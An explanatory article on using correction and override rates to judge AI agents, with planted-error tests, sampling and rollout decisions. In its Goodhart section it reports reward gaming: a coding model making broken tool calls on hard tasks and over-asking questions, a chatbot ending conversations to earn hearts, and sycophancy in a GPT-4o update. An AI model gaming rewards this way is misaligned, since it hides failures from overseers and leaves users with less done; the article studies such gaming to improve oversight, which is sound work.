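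In the error model, an irrelevant alert is a wrong output and an override is a correction. The careful clinician overrides every irrelevant alert and no relevant ones (d = 100%, f = 0%), while the inattentive one overrides 90% of each (d = f = 90%). Their override rates are identical, but the inattentive clinician ignores 90 warnings that matter.

The quickest way past a permission prompt is to approve the agent's action, while the quickest way past a medical alert is to override the software. The same habit of clicking through can therefore produce a very low correction rate in one product and a very high one in another.

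Removing some of the irrelevant alerts would help tell the two clinicians apart. If the hospital switched off 800 of them, the careful clinician would override 100 of the remaining 200, or 50%. The inattentive clinician would still override about 90%, at least until they noticed that a larger share of the alerts was relevant.

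## What happens when the correction rate becomes a target?

Reviewers can start clicking through prompts or alerts even when nobody wants them to. Once a company rewards a low correction rate, people also have a reason to lower it, and training can push the agent to lower it too. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975, claiming that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). McIntyre (2000) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the more general version from 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

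A correction rate can improve without better work in three ways:

- The agent changes its behaviour, for example by avoiding hard tasks or making mistakes that are harder to see.
- The product changes what people see or what the software counts, as when a completion tool raises its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions.
- The reviewers approve work that they would once have corrected.

Choosing an agent by its correction rate can mislead even if none of this happens. Suppose a team tests ten versions on 300 tasks each, and all ten have a true correction rate of 4%. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 2.4% on average, so the version the team picks will look much better than it is. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this effect, because selecting for an imperfect measure always selects partly for noise.

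### How Cursor turned user reactions into rewards

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Companies usually train coding models this way in simulated projects, but programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, so Cursor also uses the reactions of real programmers.

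Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for serious declines, and releases the new version. This takes about five hours. Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the responses are to almost the same model that it is training. Using older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

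In tests on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or the number of users. Latency also fell by 10.3%, and faster answers may have prevented some of the complaints. If the rewards came from the same kinds of reaction, these gains show that the training improved the measures it targeted, but they are weak evidence about errors that users missed.

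Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without writing better code. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a broken request to read a file or run a command, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns one point and a failure loses one. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, while a broken call earns zero. Suppose also that 70 of 100 tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other 30 have a 20% chance. An agent that attempts them all completes an average of 63 + 6 = 69. An agent that breaks off the 30 hard tasks completes an average of only 63, but its recorded success rate is 63/70, or 90%.

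Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. In the example, the agent would then lose a full point for a broken call, so even a poor attempt would score better.

The other loophole involved questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. An invented example shows how this could look on a dashboard:

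| Per 1,000 requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that get an edit | 900 | 500 |
| Edits that users keep | 720 | 450 |
| Share of edits kept | 80% | 90% |
| Share of requests with a kept edit | 72% | 45% |

The share of edits kept rises by ten points while users get far less done. Tracking the share of requests attempted would also reveal the problem, because that share drops from 90% to 50%. Cursor was monitoring Composer's edit rate, saw it fall, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

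Meta's experience shows that small details of a reward determine the form gaming takes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would give an answer a heart. In a randomised live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

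People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Meta's chatbot therefore learned to end conversations, unlike Composer, which learned to prolong them with questions. A version with a third of the weight on hearts did less damage. It gained 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

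### Do real users expose gaming sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that gaming is a bigger risk when a model trains on live reactions, since the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores them. But they argue that gaming is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt at gaming alerts Cursor to a flaw it can fix.

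Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the simulated one to get a better reward.

However, Cursor's argument only works for faults that users notice. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets an unnecessary question will probably be annoyed. If the programmer instead gets a date function that fails in leap years, they may well keep it, and Composer is rewarded for the bug. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears a week later can't change the reward. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result.

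Cursor says that even the excess of questions came to light through its monitoring, and monitoring works in simulations too. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a project. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring tools.

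OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering to users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users seemed to like it in a live test.

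The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It began a full rollback on Monday. Wide use exposed the fault within days, which is consistent with Cursor's argument. But the test users' reactions had helped get the update released.

Some faults are pleasant for the user, which makes complaints even less likely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave them with distorted beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. This suggests that training on such ratings could reward the harmful parts of those conversations. It doesn't prove that users preferred those parts, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

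### When careless approvals become training data

Inattentive review can also make the next version of an agent harder to review. Mitchell and colleagues set out how this could happen. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the agent to write more plans like it. The agent's summaries become more confident and easier to skim, so reviewers look less closely, and their approvals become even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it if a developer rewards approval when the aim is correct work that somebody has checked.

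In the error model, the penalty for a mistake depends heavily on the reviewers. Suppose each approval earns one point and each correction earns zero. A sound output then earns an average of 1 − f points and a wrong one earns 1 − d, so the penalty for a mistake is d − f. This is 0.78 points with the alert reviewers from the earlier example and 0.29 with the tired ones. Training on the tired reviewers' decisions would discourage mistakes less than half as strongly.

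The approved outputs would also be worse training examples. With an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, 2.2% of the outputs the alert reviewers approve are wrong, compared with 7.3% for the tired reviewers. These are mostly mistakes that people find hard to see, so training on them could teach an agent to make more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed agent. But companies do train on the data it would need. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on Copilot interactions from users on individual plans, but not business plans, unless they opt out. The data include outputs that people "accepted or modified". GitHub reported that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. The increase could mean that the code was better, or that it more closely resembled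 what busy people accept. Mitchell and colleagues argue that before developers train on approvals, they should check them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

### Reviewers with a reason not to correct

Corrections take time, so a speed target also limits corrections. Suppose an approval takes 4 minutes and a correction takes 15, and a reviewer has to finish 100 items in an eight-hour day. Approving everything takes 400 minutes, which leaves 80. Each correction adds 11 minutes, so the reviewer can make at most seven. If the agent gets ten items wrong, at least three errors go uncorrected, and the correction rate can't rise above 7% however many errors the agent makes.

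Meta (2022) recognised this risk when it tried to speed up code review. It had found that engineers were less satisfied when their slowest reviews took longer, and it made the waiting time of those reviews its main target. To discourage rubber-stamping, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. One new tool reminded reviewers about neglected changes and cut the average waiting time by 7%. Another suggested the next change to review and raised the number of review actions per day by 17%. Meta didn't report what happened to Eyeball Time, so it is unclear whether reviewers looked as carefully as before.

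The pressure has probably grown since then. DX's *What are code reviews even for?* reports that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours at Meta is falling as agents write more of the code, and that some large groups have thousands of reviews waiting.

Managers can also penalise disagreement with the software directly. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has an algorithm called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. The news outlet STAT found that the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for a 20-day estimate (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). STAT's journalists describe this as an overall target, which might let long and short stays offset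 each other, but they also write that employees who didn't follow the estimates closely risked losing their jobs (Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*).

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the nH Predict algorithm as a planning aid and maintains that only physicians deny coverage, without relying on it. Whatever the court decides, a target like the one STAT reported would make the algorithm look accurate whether or not it was, because stays will usually end up close to the estimate if staff have to keep them there.

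Teams with a goal for automation face a similar conflict. Suppose a manager has promised that an agent will process 80% of invoices without help, and it now processes 75%. The team could improve the agent or tell staff to stop fixing "minor" mistakes. The second is quicker, and the log would show the same improvement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work not benefit from its approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

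A minimum correction rate would encourage reviewers to make unnecessary corrections. If a company expects diligent reviewers to correct 10% of outputs but the agent gets only 3% wrong, at least seven in ten corrections by reviewers who meet that target will be needless.

### Measures to read together

A second measure can reveal gaming if the same trick doesn't improve both.

| How the correction rate improves | Measure to read beside it |
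|---|---|
| The agent attempts fewer tasks | Share of tasks attempted |
| The agent breaks off tasks it would fail | Completed tasks as a share of all tasks started |
| The agent's mistakes become harder to see | Errors in a random sample of accepted work |
| The product shows or counts fewer outputs | Accepted outputs per opportunity, under a fixed definition |
| Reviewers rush | Reading time and the share of planted errors caught |
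| Reviewers avoid corrections that hurt their own figures | Errors found by checkers with no stake in those figures |

These measures also need interpretation. An agent that attempts every task may be failing to ask necessary questions, so the team should read a sample of the questions it does ask. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers both the change in their approval rate and the defects that people found later. Reviewers who see only the approval rate might reject a few sound changes to look careful.

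A second measure can also become a target. A reviewer who knows about Eyeball Time can leave a change open on the screen without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to any attempt to monitor reviewers, and that employers could also use such data to judge their staff's performance.

Cursor's two published measures of user reactions detect hidden errors poorly, even together. If Composer's mistakes became harder to notice, users would keep more of its edits and send fewer complaints, so both measures would improve.

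Meta found a more useful pair of scores while developing chatbots that play characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta scored each new version with a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. By this measure, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from live users, well above the usual 50–65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a live test, average engagement among people who used the chatbots was 2.9% lower with version 12. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two scores as a warning and aims to keep both below 65%.

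## How can correction rates be used to decide how much independence an agent gets?

A team that wants to use a correction rate in a rollout decision also has to measure how many errors its reviewers miss and how often they change sound work. It has to plan these measurements before the trial starts.

### Setting up the count

The team first chooses the unit it will count, such as one drafted reply or one command, and decides how long after acceptance an edit or undo still counts as a correction. It also keeps a separate count for each type of task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a login credential. Pooling task types can also hide a rising rejection rate in one of them. If rejections fall from 4% to 2% on 900 restarts but rise from 10% to 28% on 100 database changes, the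 pooled rate stays at 4.6%.

The denominator should include every proposal the agent made. Jarmak notes that leaving out proposals people rejected or never answered removes failures from the record. Reviewers should also record what they changed before approving. A reviewer might approve every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting its date range. The approval rate would be 100%, yet the agent would make the same mistake every time if it worked alone.

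Reviewers can choose a reason for each correction from a short list, such as wrong decision, unclear wording, personal preference or information the agent couldn't have had. The team can then separate errors from needless corrections. It should also assign tasks to reviewers at random and compare their correction rates. If one person corrects 2% of drafts and another corrects 12% of similar ones, the average depends mostly on who reviewed the drafts.

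There is no established correction rate at which an agent should get more independence. Jarmak found a practitioner's article that proposed a cut-off of about 95% unmodified approvals but reported no measurements to support it. Any cut-off also requires enough tasks to estimate the rate reliably. If reviewers approve 9 of 10 proposals unmodified, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%, while if they approve 90 of 100, it is probably between 82% and 95%.

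### Planting errors

The team measures the detection rate d by inserting known mistakes into the review queue and counting how many of them reviewers correct. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking reviewers with planted errors and giving those who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

Planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, so past mistakes with names and dates changed are a good source. The set should include mistakes that reviewers caught as well as ones they missed, because missed errors alone would be harder to spot than the agent's average error.

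Fifty planted errors give a rough estimate of d. If reviewers catch 40 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about ±11 points. Planting 200 errors would halve that margin. Fifty are far too few to judge individual reviewers, because ten reviewers would see only five each, and someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

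The most serious risk is that a planted error passes review and does real harm. Anthropic avoided this in its planted-command experiment by changing only the text that testers saw. A company that plants a wrong refund in a live queue needs software that stops the payment after approval, and that software can fail. Jarmak built an approval queue for an agent and later found some of its scripts let actions through when a component was missing. Software that handles planted errors should hold items back when something breaks.

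Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time and may change how they work. If 1% of an agent's drafts are wrong and the team adds planted errors at a rate of 2%, reviewers see about three times as many errors. They may become more alert, and then the measured detection rate will apply only while the planting continues. The team also has to leave planted errors out of the correction rate, because 20 planted errors in 1,000 drafts, with 16 caught, would add about 1.6 percentage points to it.

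Staff may object to secret tests, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company can reduce this problem by telling staff that it plants errors, without saying which ones, and by reporting results only for groups.

### What a 3% rejection rate could mean

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts (c), and the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands (d). With these values, the error model's formula, e = (c − f)/(d − f), gives very different error rates (e) depending on f, the share of sound commands that users reject.

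| Needless rejections (f) | Share of rejections that were justified | Estimated error rate (e) | Wrong commands expected in 200 approved ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 22% | 39 |
| 2% | 39% | 8.6% | 15 |
| 2.9% | 4% | 0.9% | 2 |

A more precise value of d would barely narrow this range. With 1,053 testers, the 95% range for d is about 11.5% to 15.7%, and across it the estimate in the top row varies only from 19% to 26%. Measuring f well enough is hard, because if f is near 2%, estimating it to within half a point takes about 3,000 commands that someone has already confirmed are sound. When reviewers catch so few errors, the rejection rate is nearly useless as a measure of the agent.

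These estimates also assume that users catch ordinary wrong commands as often as the testers caught dangerous ones. A command that runs the wrong set of tests may be easier or harder to notice than one that deletes a database. If users caught half of all wrong commands, the estimate with f = 0 would be 6% instead of 22%. A team therefore needs to plant every kind of error that matters, including the less alarming ones.

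### Checking accepted work again

The team would learn more from rechecking 200 approved commands than from the 3% rate, because the expected counts of 39, 15 and 2 are easy to tell apart. The team should draw the sample at random from accepted work and give it to someone who didn't do the original review. The same person can check a sample of corrected outputs to see how many corrections were necessary. Together, the two samples give a direct estimate of the agent's error rate.

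Jarmak recommends checking plenty of the cases in which errors are most likely to go unnoticed, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of work. Suppose an agent handles 9,000 routine requests, of which 1% go wrong, and 1,000 large refunds, of which 8% go wrong. A checker who examines 200 of each finds 2 errors in the routine requests and 16 in the refunds. The raw error rate is 18/400, or 4.5%, but the weighted rate is 1.7%.

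The team waits for delayed corrections, such as code reverts, later code fixes or repeat contacts from customers, before it finalizes the count. It has to link each correction to the original decision, or a failure discovered late will stay recorded as a success.

Some failures are too rare for a trial to measure. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without deleting the wrong database to show that it does so less than once in 10,000 tasks. Jarmak would always require human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, no matter how good the agent's record is.

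### Choosing which cases a person reviews

A team can also let an agent act alone on some cases and send the rest to a person. *READY or Not* describes a way to choose which cases to send and to test the choice. The researchers tried it on 750 audits of medical records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems answered every question and stated their confidence as a percentage. The method then has four steps:

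1. Record whether each answer was right and how confident the system was.
2. On a random half of the cases, try different confidence cut-offs. The rule accepts answers at or above the cut-off and sends the others to a person. Choose the cut-off that needs the least review while meeting the reliability target plus a safety margin. In the main test, the target was 76% and the margin five points.
3. Freeze the cut-off.
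4. Apply it to the other half of the cases. The rule qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit for its reliability also meets the target.

Reliability here describes the agent and the reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

For Claude Sonnet 5, the chosen cut-off sent 29.6% of cases to review, and about 83.8% of the accepted answers were right. The researchers assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, which gives a reliability of 85.6% (0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90). GPT-5.4 was about as accurate without review (72.8%, against 72.5% for Sonnet 5) but needed people to review 39.2% of cases, because its confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

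The 90% success rate is an assumption, and no reviewers took part. To show how much depends on it, the researchers calculated the lowest rate at which each rule would still qualify: 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna's rule would no longer qualify if the actual rate were more than one percentage point below the assumed 90%.

A review also counts as a success when the reviewer leaves a right answer alone. The published figures imply that roughly 46% of the answers Sonnet 5 would send to review were already right. If reviewers spoiled none of those, they would have to fix about 40% of the wrong answers to reach a 67.7% success rate, and about 82% to reach 90%. In the experiment with hidden programming faults, people fixed 39%. A company that uses this method should first measure how well its own reviewers do on the cases the rule would send them.

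One rule that had looked good failed when tested on fresh cases. GLM-5.2 needed review in only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% reliability on the second half, but its lower confidence limit of 72.5% was too low to qualify. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported only five different confidence values, and no cut-off met the target without sending every case to a person.

If the company changes its target or its estimate of the reviewers' success rate, it can recalculate from the same records. It needs to run the agent again to collect new records after a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles.

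### A guarantee for unreviewed answers

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) focuses on the error rate among answers that nobody reviews. In its setup, one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the software releases the answer. If not, the first model tries again, up to a maximum number of rounds, after which the task goes to a human expert. Each combination of threshold and round limit is a possible rule.

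Before deployment, the organisation runs the models on pilot tasks and assigns each task one of the thresholds at random. Whenever an answer passes, an expert marks it right or wrong. The pilot ends after a fixed number of these judgements. For each rule, the organisation then calculates the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were the highest it will tolerate. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and experts find no errors in 88 answers that a rule would have released. With a true error rate of 5%, the chance of this is 0.95^88, or 1.1%.

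Three thresholds and ten round limits make 30 rules, and testing so many makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Cho and Sun use a statistical correction to limit the chance of approving any bad rule. In their case study, the limit is 10%. At that setting, 88 answers without an error are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten rounds. With one error, approval takes 128 answers. The organisation then picks the approved rule with the highest estimated share of released answers. If no rule passes, experts handle every task. The procedure guarantees, with at least 90% confidence, that no more than 5% of the answers released under the chosen rule are wrong.

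The case study used 8,495 questions about financial reports. The chosen rules released an average of 2.5% of answers without review when based on 1,000 expert judgements, and 24.2% when based on 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, so the extra judgements allowed more automation without changing the AI models. Simpler rules that used no expert judgements and released an answer after three or five high scores in a row either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

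Collecting enough evidence can take many judgements. On a harder set of questions, no rule passed at the 5% tolerance after 800 judgements, even though one had an error rate of 1.5%. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and the tolerance. In simulations, it rose from 600 for a gap of five percentage points to 16,300 for a gap of one.

The guarantee assumes the experts' judgements are correct. Cho and Sun took most of their labels from automated grading against the dataset's answers, with corrections from the source documents, so they didn't test how well experts would judge in practice. If experts noticed only half the errors and never marked a right answer as wrong, a rule that passed at 5% could have a true error rate of 10%. The guarantee also holds only if both AI models stay the same and later tasks resemble the pilot tasks.

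Neither method relies on the everyday correction rate. Both use cases in which someone has established whether the agent was right.

### Rates that are too low or too high

Between formal tests, a team can still use the correction rate as a warning sign if it has worked out what rate to expect. With e = 5%, d = 80% and f = 2%, the expected rate is 5.9%. A rise to 15% could mean that the agent is making more mistakes, or that reviewers distrust it and are redoing sound work. A fall to 3% could mean a better agent or less careful reviewers. A fall to 1.5% must be at least partly due to the reviewers, because with f = 2% they would correct 2% of outputs even if the agent made no mistakes.

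Young points out that ordinary usage figures look best when reviewers rubber-stamp the agent's work, because the agent then completes many tasks with few escalations and no overrides. Recording how often people actually review the work would help reveal the problem.

US bank supervisors don't offer a standard override rate for agents. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies issued revised guidance on models. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraws the 2011 guidance and doesn't mention overrides. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable requirements for the models it covers.

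The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get problems fixed. A bank could apply this to an agent by having people outside the project recheck accepted work.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems include the ability to override or disregard an output and awareness of automation bias. A reviewer who is able to override outputs may never do so, and planted errors would show whether that reviewer is paying attention.

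### When approval prompts disappear

Giving an agent more independence can remove the corrections that a team used to judge it. Claude Code users have approved far fewer actions since Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, so their rejection rate no longer covers most of the agent's work.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the automated classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Those prompts come from sessions in which the classifier has already blocked several actions, so a rejection rate based on them isn't comparable with the earlier 3%.

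The classifier's own block rate isn't a good replacement, because it depends on both how often the agent tries something risky and how well the classifier recognises risk. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but someone would have to check a sample of blocked and allowed actions to know how many decisions were right.

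Usage figures also become harder to interpret once an agent runs on a schedule, because people start fewer tasks by hand. Young notes that a company that has delegated work successfully can show the same decline in use as one that has given up on the agent.

Once a team stops fully reviewing every task, it can still fully review a random sample to keep some of the information it would otherwise lose. The software should select these tasks after the agent has finished them, so that the selection can't affect the agent's work. If a sampled task includes an action that is hard to undo, the review has to happen before the action takes effect. Sampling also gives reviewers regular practice with ordinary cases.

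Teams need to review enough randomly chosen tasks to detect a change in the error rate in time to act on it. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and people review a random 3% of them, or 300. If the error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the team would need about 750 reviewed tasks from before the change and 750 from after it to detect the difference reliably. Collecting the second 750 would take two and a half months. Reviewing a larger share just after each rollout step or new version would shorten the wait.

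### A worked decision

Suppose an online shop has an agent that drafts replies to three kinds of request, and staff review every draft. The shop sets two rules in advance. The agent may send replies without review if the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% are wrong. Staff will stop using its drafts if more than 3% pass review with a mistake.

The shop records corrections for four weeks and waits two more for complaints and repeat contacts. A second team then examines every correction and a random sample of accepted drafts.

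| | Delivery questions | Address changes | Small refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 2,000 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Corrected | 80 (4%) | 12 (4%) | 80 (4%) |
| Corrections that were needed | 20 | 6 | 60 |
| Planted errors caught | 38 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Errors found in accepted drafts | 2 of 600 | 0 of 150 | 30 of 600 |
| Estimated error rate | 1.3% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Upper limit for the error rate | 2.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
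| Decision | Widen | Hold | Roll back |

The correction rate is 4% for all three kinds of request. For delivery questions, reviewers fixed real errors in 1% of drafts, and the second check suggests that they missed errors in another 0.3%. Without review, customers would receive all of these errors, so the shop compares its limit with the combined rate of 1.3%. Allowing for chance, that rate could be as high as 2.7%, which is still under the limit. The shop lets the agent answer 10% of delivery questions without review and keeps a random share of those under full review.

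The agent may be good enough at address changes too, but 300 drafts are too few to rule out an error rate well above 3%. Staff continue to review every address-change draft while the shop collects more evidence.

For small refunds, reviewers caught only 40% of the planted errors, and about 4.8% of all drafts passed review with a mistake. The 95% range for that figure is entirely above 3%. Staff go back to writing these replies themselves, and the agent's drafts go only to the log until a new version passes the same checks.
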